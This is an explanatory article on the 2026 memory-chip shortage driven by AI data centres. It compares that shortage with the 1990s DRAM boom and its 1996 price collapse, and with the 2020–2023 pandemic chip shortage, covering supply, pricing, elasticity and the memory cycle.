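# The 2026 AI memory shortage compared with the pandemic chip shortage and the 1990s RAM boom

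## How the memory market works, and the comparisons made in February 2026

The memory shortage of 2026 is a worldwide scarcity of the chips that store data in computers, phones, cars and games consoles. It arose as companies built data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), whose owners buy a rising share of the memory that a few manufacturers can make. By 10 February the research firm Counterpoint estimated that the price of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, had risen 80 to 90 per cent since the start of the quarter, according to Climateer Investing's *How and When the Memory Chip Shortage Will End* (2026), a repost from the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

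In February 2026, journalists and analysts compared the memory shortage with two earlier ones. In the Covid-19 chip shortage of 2020 to 2023, carmakers and electronics firms could not get enough of many kinds of chips. In the first half of the 1990s, the spread of Windows PCs made memory scarce and expensive, until its price collapsed in 1996.

*Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis*, a Bloomberg article by Mochizuki and two co-authors (2026), compares the memory shortage with the pandemic chip shortage. It describes "echoes" of the earlier shortage, which paralysed carmakers from Ford to Volkswagen, led phone makers to stockpile chips at exorbitant prices and set off a worldwide campaign to build chip factories closer to home. The two shortages are alike in their effects on customers, but the scarce parts in the pandemic were mostly cheap, basic chips for cars and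 for controlling power, which come from different factories than memory does. The article attributes the pandemic shortage to an unexpected surge in demand from people working at home, and the 2026 shortage to the memory makers' turn towards AI. It therefore traces both shortages to demand, although the first is commonly blamed on logistics.

The comparison with the 1990s is much less detailed in the general press. On 25 February, Combs opened *From PlayStations to smartphones, how the AI-induced RAM shortage might affect you*, a report for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, by remarking that RAM had not dominated the headlines so much since the mid-1990s. Combs compared only the news coverage, gave no prices or causes from the 1990s, and did not mention the pandemic shortage.

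Specialists had gone further. In *Memory Mania*, published on 6 February, Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) compared the shortage with four earlier memory booms: the Windows boom that began in 1993, the smartphone and cloud boom of 2010, the server boom of 2017–2018 and the boom of the pandemic years. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of the memory market. They found that the earlier booms had tended to turn into slumps within one or two years, but they expected this one to be bigger and last longer. Judging that forecast requires knowing how makers produce and sell memory.

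### DRAM, NAND flash and high-bandwidth memory

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which most people call RAM, holds the data a computer or phone is currently using. It stores each bit, a one or a zero, in a cell made of a transistor and a capacitor, which is charged for one value and empty for the other. The charge leaks away, so a circuit has to keep restoring it, and the data disappears when the power goes off.

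For decades, makers cut the cost of DRAM by shrinking its cells, but this has become very hard. According to Patel and colleagues, today's capacitors are almost a hundred times as tall as they are wide and hold only tens of thousands of electrons each, so small manufacturing flaws can cause errors. In its best years, the industry increased the number of bits it could fit in a given area about a hundredfold within a decade. Over the past decade, that number only about doubled. Falling costs used to lower prices even when demand was strong. Now that costs are falling much more slowly, the price of DRAM depends more on the number of factories and on demand.

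NAND flash, the memory used in USB sticks, phones and solid-state drives, keeps its data without power. It also became scarce. *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*, a Reuters report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in December 2025, described a shortage of almost every type of memory, with prices in some segments more than doubling.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in eight or twelve layers and placed next to an AI processor, which can then read data from it very quickly. A Blackwell processor from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, comes with 192 gigabytes of HBM, six times what a powerful modern PC would need, according to Mochizuki. A rack of 72 such processors holds 13.4 terabytes, enough for a thousand high-end phones. Makers produce HBM on the same lines as conventional DRAM, the trade's name for all other DRAM, so making more of one leaves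 less capacity for the other.

Conventional DRAM and NAND flash are commodities. Chips of a given type follow a common standard, so a PC maker can usually switch suppliers, and suppliers compete on price. HBM is closer to a custom product.

### Wafers, fabs and sunk costs

Memory chips start as patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that the maker later cuts into separate chips. The industry measures its output in bits, because a chip made today holds far more than a chip of the same size did in 1995. Bit supply, the total memory capacity that makers turn out, is the product of three numbers:

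bit supply = wafers processed × bits per wafer × share of chips that work

The last of these is the yield. A maker can therefore raise its bit supply without a new building by moving to a finer manufacturing process. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung's newest DRAM process gets about 70 per cent more bits from a wafer than the one two generations older, if yields are equal. But the newer process has a lower yield at first. If its yield were 60 per cent of the older one's, the gain would be almost nil, since 1.7 × 0.6 is 1.02. The factory also loses production time while engineers change the machines. The extra bits arrive as yields improve.

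Anything beyond that takes a new factory, or fab. A fab for advanced memory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and then the maker needs more months to install equipment, raise yields and increase output. A maker that decides to build at the height of a shortage is therefore betting on the market several years later.

Once a fab is built, most of its cost is sunk, and the maker cannot get the money back by stopping production. Suppose a chip costs $1 in materials, power and wages, and its share of the building and machines adds $2. If the price drops from $4 to $2, the maker loses $1 on each chip by ordinary accounting. If it shuts the line, it still carries the $2 for the building and machines, with no income to set against it. It therefore does better to keep running as long as the price stays above $1. Makers do cut back in deep slumps, when stocks pile up or prices come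 close to the cost of materials, power and wages, but only after prices have fallen a long way. Patel and colleagues put the share of capacity in use at about 95 per cent in a strong boom and as low as 50 per cent in a bad downturn.

### Contract prices and spot prices

Large buyers such as PC and phone makers get most of their memory at a contract price, which they agree with a supplier for a set period. That period can be long in normal times, but it shrank in 2026. A manager at a laptop maker told Mochizuki's team that Samsung had begun to review its contracts about once a quarter, rather than the usual once a year. But some of the biggest customers, the largest AI hardware companies, told IEEE Spectrum that they had secured their chips as far ahead as 2028.

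The spot price is what a buyer pays for immediate delivery on the open market. Small firms without contracts buy there, as do larger firms when their contracts do not cover their needs. The spot market is small, and its price moves sooner and more sharply than the contract price. By February a growing number of retailers and middlemen were changing their prices every day.

Different measures of DRAM prices can show different trends, so a spot price from one boom and an average selling price from another make a poor comparison. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, a newsletter from the chip research firm TechInsights, noted that the average selling price of DRAM, which is the makers' revenue divided by the amount they sold, rose fastest in 2024 and then rose more and more slowly. The spot price per bit, however, began to soar in May 2025. The average includes HBM, which sells at higher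 prices, and Hutcheson read the difference as a sign that DRAM had split into two markets.

### Price elasticity of demand

How far prices move when memory runs short depends on how readily buyers go without it. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each one per cent change in price:

elasticity = percentage change in quantity ÷ percentage change in price

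The price elasticity of demand is normally negative, because people buy less when the price rises. Suppose buyers want 100 million gigabytes of memory at $4 a gigabyte, but makers can deliver only 95 million. The price has to rise until buyers cut their purchases by 5 per cent. With an elasticity of −1, a 5 per cent rise, to $4.20, is enough. With an elasticity of −0.25, each 1 per cent rise in price reduces purchases by only 0.25 per cent, so the price has to rise by 20 per cent, to $4.80. The makers then take in $456 million, compared with $400 million without the shortage, despite shipping less memory.

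If makers instead bring 105 million gigabytes to the same market, the price has to fall by 20 per cent, to $3.20, before buyers will take it all, and revenue drops to $336 million. Whether makers have a very good year or a very bad one therefore depends on whether they produce 5 per cent too little or 5 per cent too much.

Patel and colleagues call demand for memory elastic, though they add that this is always in dispute. The elasticity depends largely on how long buyers have to adjust. A phone maker with a finished design needs the memory in that design at almost any price. Given a year or two, its engineers can design a phone that uses less memory, and its customers can keep their old phones longer.

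The figures from early 2026 suggest that demand was very inelastic in the short run. Mochizuki reported an estimate by the brokerage GF Securities that supply fell short of demand by 4 per cent for DRAM and 3 per cent for NAND flash. The price of one type of DRAM rose by 75 per cent between December and January. The two DRAM figures imply an elasticity of about −0.05, which is probably too extreme because the real gap was larger than GF's estimate. GF had not counted the low stocks in some industries, and fear widened the gap further. Kelt Reeves, who runs the custom PC maker Falcon Northwest, described a "stampede" for inventory after the American maker Micron decided to end Crucial, its consumer memory brand.

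### The memory cycle

The memory cycle is a recurring pattern of shortage, high prices, new factories, glut and price collapse. It occurs because factories are slow to build, their costs are sunk, and demand barely responds to price in the short run.

A memory boom often begins with a new kind of machine. The PC, the smartphone and the cloud data centre each raised the number of devices in use and the amount of memory in each one. Existing fabs were close to full, so prices rose. The same high prices and profits then led the makers to order new fabs at about the same time, though none could sell the extra output for years.

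Customers make demand harder to judge when they fear running short, because they may order more than they need or place the same order with several suppliers, which the trade calls double ordering. Patel and colleagues write that during the pandemic, memory makers found it increasingly difficult to tell real demand from panic.

The new fabs open at around the same time. Customers who have stockpiled stop buying and use up what they have. Prices fall, but makers keep their lines running because the money to build them is already spent, and the move to finer processes that began in the boom keeps increasing the number of bits on each wafer. The slump lasts until makers have cut investment deeply and the weakest have left the business. The industry then has little spare capacity when demand next jumps.

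The fall in the number of makers shows how harsh the slumps have been. More than 20 companies produced advanced memory in 1990, but now South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, along with Micron, control almost the whole market, according to *Электронный пузырь* ("The electronic bubble"), an October 2026 article in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ.

The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market* calls these booms and busts predictable, but their timing has been harder to predict than the order of events. Patel and colleagues note that jumps in demand often caught the makers off guard. Estimates of a typical cycle's length also depend on which part of the cycle they cover. Patel and colleagues' figure of one or two years covers the period from the start of an unusually strong boom to its turn. Jian Shi Cortesi, a fund manager at GAM Investment Management whom Fahrutdinov quoted in February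 2026, put the whole rise and fall at three to four years and thought the current cycle had already outlasted its predecessors.

### The dispute over the word "supercycle"

In the memory trade, a supercycle is an unusually large or long upswing. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, uses the word for 2017–2018, and Patel and colleagues use it for 1993 and 2010 as well. All three upswings ended in a slump, so a supercycle in this sense is still part of the ordinary cycle.

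In November 2025, Hutcheson objected to calling a run of high DRAM prices a super-cycle. Economists, Hutcheson wrote, use the term for a sustained expansion that often lasts decades and comes from a change as broad as electrification or the car. Hutcheson saw the high prices partly as a classic reversal after the glut of 2023, when the industry held 31 weeks of memory in stock. Hutcheson thought AI itself might be a super-cycle, with memory "along for the ride".

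Mochizuki's Bloomberg article uses "supercycle" in a still stronger sense, to mean a wave of adoption so large that it distorts or even ends the old cycle of boom and bust. An investor who takes the word in the trade's sense should expect a crash at the end, while one who takes it in Mochizuki's sense may conclude that no crash is coming. Hutcheson's definition leaves open whether a crash will come, since a long expansion in AI could contain several booms and slumps in memory, as the long rise of microelectronics did.

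Hutcheson's own firm, TechInsights, had made a bolder claim a month earlier. Its *Beyond the Supercycle* (2025) announced a "Memory Hypercycle" that surpassed every earlier supercycle in scope and duration. The claim about duration could only be a forecast, because the spot price of DRAM had then been rising sharply for only about five months.

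## The 1990s RAM boom and the collapse of 1996

The memory boom that began in 1992 ended in 1996 with a glut and a collapse in prices, and several manufacturers then stopped making memory. The industry had invested little for several years before the boom, following a shortage and then a slump at the end of the 1980s.

### The shortage of 1988

In 1985 a price war drove most American makers, including Intel, out of DRAM. The United States accused Japanese makers of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home, and in 1986 the two governments signed an agreement on semiconductors. The US Department of Commerce then set a minimum price for each Japanese maker based on its costs, while Japan's trade ministry pressed the makers to limit production. When PC sales recovered, memory ran short, and in 1988 spot prices rose steeply. The agreement contributed to the shortage,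 as did the makers' switch from the 256-kilobit chip to the 1-megabit chip, which initially had poor yields.

Prices fell again from 1989. Patel and colleagues describe a long slump in which fiercer competition and thinner margins pushed American and European firms out of the business, while the remaining firms added little capacity. Japanese makers, then the largest group, reacted slowly when demand picked up. According to *Memories Worldwide* (1995), a series of reports from the Californian market research firm Dataquest, they did not increase capital spending until the last quarter of 1993. By then, memory had been short for about a year.

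### More PCs, and more memory in each

The new demand came mainly from Windows, Microsoft's graphical system for PCs. Older PCs mostly ran one program at a time and displayed text. A text screen of 25 lines of 80 characters takes up about 4 kilobytes, but a Windows screen of 640 by 480 dots in 16 colours takes up about 150 kilobytes. Windows also kept several programs open at once, and the programs were larger. When memory ran out, Windows moved data to the hard disk, which is far slower, so a few extra megabytes made a PC noticeably faster.

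Patel and colleagues estimate that the memory in an average PC rose from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8 megabytes, while the number of PCs sold grew at roughly double-digit rates. Figures from the time are broadly consistent. In 1994 a typical PC with Intel's 486 processor had 4 megabytes, and one with the newer Pentium needed at least 8. Dataquest put worldwide PC shipments at just under 40 million in 1993, and its *Memories Worldwide* (1997) put them at 60 million in 1995.

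The demand for memory from PCs is the number of PCs sold multiplied by the memory in each. Between 1993 and 1995, PC shipments rose by about half, while DRAM shipments, measured in megabytes, grew to 2.8 times their 1993 level. If PCs took a constant share of that DRAM, the memory sold per PC almost doubled.

PCs accounted for more than two-thirds of DRAM use, according to Dataquest. Two-thirds of the 1995 total comes to about 17 megabytes for every PC sold that year, well above the 4–8 megabytes of a typical new machine. Much of the difference was probably memory that shops added at the time of sale or that owners of older PCs bought as an upgrade. The base memory of a new PC is therefore a poor guide to total demand.

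PC makers kept adding memory even though it was not getting cheaper. Dataquest attributed this to new software that needed more memory and to falling prices for processors and other parts, which left more of a PC's budget for memory. In June 1995, Dataquest analyst Ronald Bohn described DRAM demand as "unyielding" since 1993 and expected it to hold up even if prices rose.

### The explosion at Niihama

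On 4 July 1993 an explosion and fire killed one person and stopped production at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, in western Japan. The plant made an epoxy resin for the plastic housings of chips. According to *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum caused due to foreign material contamination*, an entry in a Japanese collection of industrial accidents, foreign material set off a chemical reaction in a drum used to recover a solvent. Gas began to leak from the drum, and the leak grew worse while workers were drawing off some of the contents. The gas exploded, followed by the drum.

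The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, put the plant's share of world supply at 50 to 60 per cent. That August, Tech Monitor, a computer news service, reported Sumitomo's estimate that about 80 per cent of all chips contained this type of resin.

The price of memory jumped within days. In July Tech Monitor reported that five distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte module that had cost $33 early the previous week. Other spot prices had risen by at least 30 per cent. Large computer makers had stocks, so the increase did not affect them immediately, but firms that built a few dozen machines a day were very vulnerable to it.

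Tech Monitor reasonably called it a panic, since other resin suppliers were running well below capacity and chipmakers had resin in their own warehouses. But those stocks would last only one or two months, and in August Sumitomo was still struggling to find another source. Its own plant was expected to need at least six months to reopen, but it was working again by the end of November. The Los Angeles Times reported on 1 December that the industry association considered the shortage averted.

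In July 1993 American chipmakers took $112 of new orders for every $100 of chips they shipped, but by October orders and shipments were equal. The association thought that worry about resin might have inflated the July and August figures. If so, customers ordered more than they needed because they feared a chip shortage, which did not happen.

It is less clear when spot prices returned to normal than when they jumped. But according to Dataquest, the average price makers received per megabyte was only 2.5 per cent higher in 1993 than in 1992. A doubling that lasted for months and spread to contract prices would have raised the average much more. The explosion therefore caused a short, sharp rise in spot prices during a shortage that had already started for other reasons.

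The Kobe earthquake of January 1995 had a similar but much smaller effect. Spot prices in the United States rose by nearly 10 per cent, although Dataquest found no fundamental disruption of supply. Two weeks later, prices had begun to slip.

### A price that stopped falling

Apart from such episodes, memory prices stopped falling between 1993 and 1995 but did not spike. The table gives Dataquest's figures from June 1997, including its forecast for that year. A 4-megabit chip holds half a megabyte, and a 16-megabit chip holds two megabytes.

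| Year | DRAM revenue ($ billion) | Megabytes shipped (million) | Price per megabyte | Price of a 4-megabit chip | Price of a 16-megabit chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 14.4 | 556 | $25.92 | $11.58 | $74.11 |
| 1994 | 22.9 | 853 | $26.80 | $12.73 | $52.85 |
| 1995 | 41.8 | 1,561 | $26.75 | $13.21 | $51.76 |
| 1996 | 26.5 | 2,766 | $9.58 | $5.14 | $17.00 |
| 1997 (forecast) | 25.3 | 4,798 | $5.28 | $2.38 | $9.00 |

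The price per megabyte rose by only 3 per cent between 1993 and 1995. Revenue nearly tripled, almost entirely because makers sold 2.8 times as much memory.

Dataquest's average price for the 4-megabit chip rose by 14 per cent in two years, while its average for the 16-megabit chip, which was new and expensive in 1993, fell by 30 per cent. Patel and colleagues write that spot and contract prices of both chips rose sharply in this boom, but Dataquest's averages do not support that for the market as a whole.

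Even the 14 per cent owed much to the exchange rate. Japanese makers told Dataquest that they had held the price of the 4-megabit chip at 1,200 yen since mid-1992. The dollar averaged about 111 yen in 1993 and about 94 in 1995, so 1,200 yen rose from roughly $10.80 to $12.80, an increase of 18 per cent. The makers said they could have charged more but wanted to keep their customers. Spot prices rose strongly, but most memory was sold under contract.

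A flat price was still a big change for an industry used to falling ones. If the price had fallen at a steady 28 per cent a year from its 1993 level to its 1996 level, a megabyte would have cost about $13 in 1995, half of what buyers paid. Meanwhile, the makers' costs per megabyte were falling, and Patel and colleagues put the leading firms' gross margins well above 50 per cent.

Contract prices did not rise enough to balance supply and demand, so memory makers rationed chips among their customers. Dataquest later described 1994 and 1995 as times of allocation. In February 1995 it estimated that makers were meeting 90 per cent of demand for the most common 4-megabit chip, but less than half of demand for the version of the 16-megabit chip that PC makers wanted most.

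### Why the 16-megabit chip came late

That version was scarce for a technical reason. A Pentium processor exchanges data with memory 64 bits at a time, so if each chip delivers 4 bits, the PC needs 16 chips working side by side. Sixteen 4-megabit chips hold 8 megabytes, the minimum for a Pentium PC. Sixteen 16-megabit chips of the same design hold 32 megabytes, which at 1995 prices would have cost the PC maker more than $800.

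PC makers therefore wanted a 16-megabit chip that delivered 16 bits at a time, so that four chips would make up 8 megabytes. But memory makers had started with simpler designs, and the wider chip was harder to design and test. Dataquest estimated that it was about 18 months behind the market. In the meantime, PC makers had to use four 4-megabit chips in place of each 16-megabit chip they could not get.

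The makers knew that the change to 16-megabit chips was coming. During 1994 they bought equipment that could make those chips but used it to make 4-megabit chips. Converting such a line would take very little new equipment and would double or triple the number of bits produced from the same area of silicon. At the end of 1994 the industry was producing slightly more than 600 trillion bits a month in the two sizes combined. Dataquest calculated that monthly output would be about 550 trillion bits if all the convertible lines made 4-megabit chips, and almost 800 trillion if they all made 16-megabit chips.

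Dataquest's analysts presented these figures in a telephone briefing in March 1995. Clark Fuhs, who covered manufacturing, warned that makers were installing "hidden" capacity that would eventually reduce their need for new equipment. But Jim Handy, who covered memory, forecast that the shortage would last through 1996 because makers could not convert their lines quickly. He estimated that it would shrink from nearly 20 per cent of demand in 1994 to less than 5 per cent in 1996. Three months later Bohn forecast that the DRAM market would grow without a downturn until 1999.

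The forecasters were reasonable and had detailed surveys of both factories and customers. They expected high PC sales, and actual sales were even higher, but they underestimated how fast memory makers would master the new chip.

### Fifty new fabs

High profits led DRAM makers to build more capacity. About 20 significant companies made DRAM, and each planned its own expansion. According to Patel and colleagues, established Japanese makers and newer Korean ones opened fabs and moved quickly to finer processes. Capital spending across the chip industry at one point rose to more than 30 per cent of the value of its production, and companies announced plans for some 50 fabs in 1995 and 1996.

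Few of those 50 fabs could have opened in time to add to the 1996 glut. The extra memory came from fabs that makers had ordered earlier and from existing lines that they converted. By Dataquest's count, makers sold only 6 per cent more DRAM chips in 1996 than in 1995, but those chips held 77 per cent more memory in total. Shipments of the 16-megabit chip almost tripled, from 341 million to 996 million, while shipments of the 4-megabit chip fell by a fifth.

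If switching from one chip to the other doubled or tripled the bits from a given area of silicon, the area used for these two chips grew by roughly 27 to 43 per cent in 1996, while the memory they held grew by 78 per cent. New factory space and conversion were therefore both important, and makers could convert without announcing new buildings.

### When the shortage turned into a glut

Patel and colleagues say that demand exceeded supply in 1993 and 1994 and that the market "gradually flipped" in 1995–1996. Sources from the time suggest that prices did not fall far before the last months of 1995. In January 1995, several chip executives privately told Dataquest that they expected prices to dip in the second half of the year or later. But makers were still rationing customers in 1995, and the average price for the year was practically the same as in 1994.

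The market turned in the winter of 1995–1996. In April 1996, Dataquest published a bulletin titled "Order Rates and Lead Times Fall Further while Inventories Rise". Lead time is the wait between order and delivery, and the word "further" implies that the decline had already begun. Dunn (1997) also recalled, in *After the rude shock of 1996, equipment sales seen flat in `97*, that demand had slackened early in 1996 just as new fabs were arriving.

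The shortage began before 1993, the year usually attached to the boom. In March 1995 Dataquest dated its start to about two and a half years earlier, or autumn 1992. The boom therefore lasted more than three years before the market turned, while Patel and colleagues say such booms usually last one or two.

### The collapse in prices

In 1996 the average price of a megabyte fell by 64 per cent, to $9.58. Dunn described this as three years of price cuts arriving all at once, and three years at the steady 28 per cent decline calculated above would give about the same drop. In April 1997 Dataquest estimated that DRAM revenue had fallen by 40 per cent in 1996, to $25.2 billion. In June it reported a fall of 37 per cent, to $26.5 billion.

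Customers probably ordered less memory in early 1996 because they were using up their stocks and, with memory quickly available, no longer saw a need to order early. PC sales did not cause the collapse, as shipments rose by 20 per cent in 1996, to 72 million.

Worldwide chip sales fell 7 per cent in 1996, but sales excluding DRAM grew 6 per cent, according to *DRAM market down*, a report of Dataquest's figures in the archive of the news site Optics.org.

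The number of megabytes shipped grew by 83 per cent in 1995, when the price was stable, and by 77 per cent in 1996, when the price fell by almost two-thirds. The comparison is inexact because supply limited sales in 1995 and customers may have stockpiled some of that year's purchases, but it suggests that demand responded weakly to price within a single year. Memory makers' revenue fell by $15 billion in 1996 despite the growth in shipments.

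Retail memory prices kept falling even after the worst of the year seemed to be over. In the September/October 1996 issue of a programmers' magazine, a writer reported that 32 megabytes cost $210 at a local store. Dr. Dobb's' *Dirt Cheap DRAMs* reported that the same amount cost $88 there just before Christmas, or $2.75 a megabyte.

The companies that bought chips and assembled them into memory modules suffered much less than the chipmakers. The module companies' revenue fell 12 per cent in 1996, to $6.1 billion. Dataquest explained that they were middlemen who passed changes in chip prices on to customers, while the value they added stayed fairly stable. They also had no chip factories to pay for.

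### Attempts to cut production

In the second half of 1996, memory makers began to hold back output, which raised the price from under $4 a megabyte to nearly $5, according to Dataquest. In January 1997 Korean makers announced further cuts, and prices briefly rose again. But by the end of February the spot price was falling, and buyers found that Korean suppliers could deliver as much as they asked for. Dataquest suspected the cuts had been negligible or had never happened.

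That July, Samsung, Hyundai and LG Semicon announced that they would stop their DRAM lines for about a week. Dataquest calculated that this would remove less than 2 per cent of world capacity for the quarter, since five days are less than 6 per cent of a quarter and Korean firms made about 30 per cent of the world's DRAM. Most suppliers probably had more than a week's production in stock.

A single maker had little reason to do more. If it cut output alone, it would bear the whole loss of sales, while all its competitors would benefit from any price rise. In December 1997 Dataquest thought it very unlikely that enough makers would hold back to change the market.

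Prices kept falling. In December 1997 Micron, which many in the trade regarded as the cheapest producer of 16-megabit chips, was selling them for around $3.50. The average in 1995 had been $51.76, so the price had fallen by 93 per cent in about two years. Dataquest's June forecast had assumed an average of $9.00 for 1997, so its revenue forecast for that year was probably too high. Micron stayed profitable, but its profit fell from $72 million to $9.6 million in the quarter to November, on sales of $955 million.

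The Asian financial crisis added to the uncertainty. Micron argued that Korean makers gained little from the fall of the won because they paid for debt, materials and machines mostly in dollars and yen. Dataquest disagreed. It believed that their wages and much of their debt were in won, so their costs in dollars would fall and they could sell for less. It also expected the crisis to make new fabs harder to finance, which would eventually help demand catch up with supply.

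That was still some way off. Dataquest's *DRAM Supply/Demand Quarterly Statistics* (1998), published that January, forecast a surplus for most of the year, and for longer if makers did not restrain their investment. Korean and Japanese makers had increased production of the next generation of chips, the 64-megabit, even though these were already in surplus, because the surplus of 16-megabit chips was even greater. Taiwanese makers planned large increases in 16-megabit output and were building a new generation of fabs.

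### The makers who left

Low prices drove few makers out of the market at first. Dataquest counted 20 companies that sold 4-megabit chips under their own names in 1997, more than a year after the collapse. Some of the smaller companies had become the main suppliers of that chip because the large firms had moved on to newer chips.

Motorola announced in July 1997 that it would leave the DRAM business. It had less than 2 per cent of the market and took a charge of about $170 million, partly for technology it had agreed to buy from Siemens and partly for equipment it would no longer use. Dataquest reported that Motorola's share of the fab it was building with Siemens in Virginia would still produce 64-megabit DRAM from mid-1998 until the middle of 2000, with Siemens selling the chips.

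Larger firms followed. Texas Instruments sold its memory business to Micron in 1998. In 1999 Hyundai, whose chip business is now SK Hynix, took over LG Semicon, and NEC and Hitachi agreed to combine their DRAM operations. These deals were early steps towards an industry of three large makers. Here too, most of the factories changed owners rather than closing, so the number of makers fell much faster than the industry's capacity.

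## The pandemic chip shortage of 2020–2023

The shortage that followed the first Covid-19 lockdowns affected many industries, but car makers suffered most. They ran short mainly of cheap chips that control brakes, engines, power supplies and screens. The shortage reduced their output by about 13 million vehicles between the start of 2021 and the middle of 2023. This figure is the sum of the estimates in *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023), by the car-industry research firm S&P Global Mobility.

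### How car makers lost their place in the queue

In the first months of the pandemic, car sales fell by as much as 80 per cent in Europe, 70 per cent in China and nearly 50 per cent in the United States, according to *Coping with the auto semiconductor shortage*, an article by the consulting firm McKinsey. Car makers shut their factories and told suppliers to stop sending parts. The suppliers then cut their chip orders.

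Meanwhile, people who worked and studied at home bought laptops, monitors and games consoles, and companies bought servers. McKinsey calculated that the car industry's demand for chips in 2020 was about 15 percentage points below a pre-pandemic forecast, while chip sales to most other industries beat their forecasts by 5 to 9 per cent on average. Chipmakers gave the capacity freed by the car industry to these other customers. By then chipmakers were using close to 90 per cent of their capacity, which many in the industry regard as full because delivery times grow disproportionately above that level.

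Car sales recovered in the second half of 2020, sooner than car makers had expected. American car factories returned to their 2019 output in July and stayed at that level until October, but production began to fall again in November, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn't Over (Yet)* (2022). Even before the pandemic, chips took three to four months from order to shipment, so the cars built that summer probably contained chips that suppliers had ordered before the cuts or had in stock.

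When the car industry renewed its orders, it had to wait behind everyone else. Other industries often sign binding contracts for six to twelve months or more, but car parts suppliers usually committed for only a few weeks or months. To move these suppliers to the front, a chipmaker would have had to break firmer commitments to its other customers.

Car makers were also several steps removed from the factories that made their chips. A car maker typically buys a finished control unit from a parts supplier, which buys the chip from a chip company, which may order it from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Mark Liu, chairman of Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry, told TIME magazine how the company had answered car makers' complaints: "You are my customer's customer's customer." TSMC made about 70 per cent of the microprocessors for cars' control units, but the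 car industry brought in only 3 per cent of its revenue, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* (2021).

### Why a one-dollar part could stop a car

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process, called a node, after a size in nanometres, and a larger number means an older process. The newest processors in 2021 came from 5-nanometre lines. The US government found the worst shortages in microcontrollers (small computers on a single chip) made on 40- to 250-nanometre lines and in analog chips (which handle power and signals) made on 40- to 800-nanometre lines. Chips from these older processes, known as mature-node chips, are cheap and reliable. The consulting firm Roland Berger estimated that they made up 95 per cent of the more than 1,000 chips in an average petrol car.

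Bloomberg's *Why Shortages of a $1 Chip Sparked a Global Economic Crisis* (2021) uses the example of the display driver, a chip that controls which points on a screen light up and can cost less than a dollar to make. A manufacturer with every other part in stock still cannot finish a product without it.

EIU's *Semiconductor shortage will weigh on auto markets* reported a forecast by the consulting firm AlixPartners that the shortage would cause the car industry to lose production of 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion of revenue in 2021. That is about $27,000 for each missing vehicle, while all the chips in an average car were worth about $500 in 2020. A car maker that lacked one chip would have paid many times its normal price, so demand for that chip was almost completely inelastic. But the production lines for it were already full, and higher prices could not increase output much within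 a few months.

Engineers also could not simply fit a newer chip. Its connections differ from the old one's, so engineers have to redesign the circuit board and may have to certify it again (Fortune, 2021). The change can affect parts as far away as the chassis. McKinsey estimated that moving production of an existing chip to another factory usually took six months, and switching to another manufacturer took a year or more. Chips for cars must also withstand vibration and temperatures from −40 to +150 °C, and suppliers have to prove that they do.

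### Too few old factories

Capacity for these chips was already short before the pandemic. Most of the lines that made them had already recovered the cost of their buildings and machines, and had nearly perfect yields. A new line would have started with lower yields and had to recover the cost of its equipment from chips that sold for about a dollar. Many of the old lines also processed 200-millimetre wafers, while toolmakers had largely switched to making machines for 300-millimetre wafers. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Shortages Grow For Mature Nodes*, some chipmakers brought old machines back from storage.

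Analysts cited by the Chicago Fed estimated that mature-node capacity was growing 2 per cent a year, compared with more than 10 per cent for the whole chip industry. McKinsey put industry-wide growth at only about 4 per cent, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Demand was growing much faster than mature-node capacity. The number of chips in an average vehicle doubled between 2017 and 2021, a rise of about 19 per cent a year, and the new 5G phone networks needed radio chips made with the same older processes.

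By December 2021 chipmakers had committed $382 billion to new capacity, but the research firm IHS Markit estimated that only 6 per cent of it, about $23 billion, would help with the older chips that cars needed. Foundries feared that duplicate orders were inflating demand, and they did not want to build capacity for car makers without a firm commitment.

### Record output in a year of shortage

The world made more chips during the shortage than ever before. The industry sold a record 1.15 trillion in 2021, and its revenue rose 26.2 per cent to $555.9 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales, Units Shipped Reach All-Time Highs in 2021*. The area of silicon wafers shipped to chipmakers grew by 14 per cent that year, according to the trade body SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Set New Records in 2021* (2022). Revenue per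 square inch of silicon therefore rose by about 11 per cent, because of higher prices, a larger share of expensive chips, or both.

These totals rule out a general fall in output as the cause. They are weaker evidence about car chips, because they also include memory and processors. The research firm Semico gave Semiconductor Engineering quite different figures for the scarcest types. In the first quarter of 2021, unit sales of power-management chips fell by 0.7 per cent while their price rose by 2.8 per cent. Semico expected unit sales of microcontrollers to fall by 1 per cent in the second quarter and their prices to rise by almost 5 per cent. The average price of the 32-bit microcontrollers that cars use had risen by more than 20 per cent in a year. Output of these chips was roughly flat, as one would expect when production lines were already full.

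Car makers received more chips than the empty showrooms suggested. Sales of chips for cars grew by 34 per cent in 2021, according to Tech Newsday (2022), a news site. Part of this growth came from higher prices and part from recovery after a very poor 2020. Each new car also contained more chips than before, and buyers kept some chips in stock while they waited for others.

### The Commerce Department's survey

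In September 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked chipmakers and their customers about orders, inventories and bottlenecks. More than 150 companies replied, including nearly every large chipmaker. The department published the answers in January 2022, in its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*.

Median demand for the chips that buyers singled out was as much as 17 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2019, and supply had not kept up. Buyers' median stock of the chips that were hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' use in 2019 to less than 5. A company with 5 days' stock has to close if a chip factory abroad closes for two or three weeks, a gap that 40 days' stock would cover.

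Respondents named a lack of factory capacity as the main bottleneck. Some also mentioned materials and the final packaging and testing of chips. The department also cited the Semiconductor Industry Association, which said chip factories had been running at more than 90 per cent of capacity since the second quarter of 2020.

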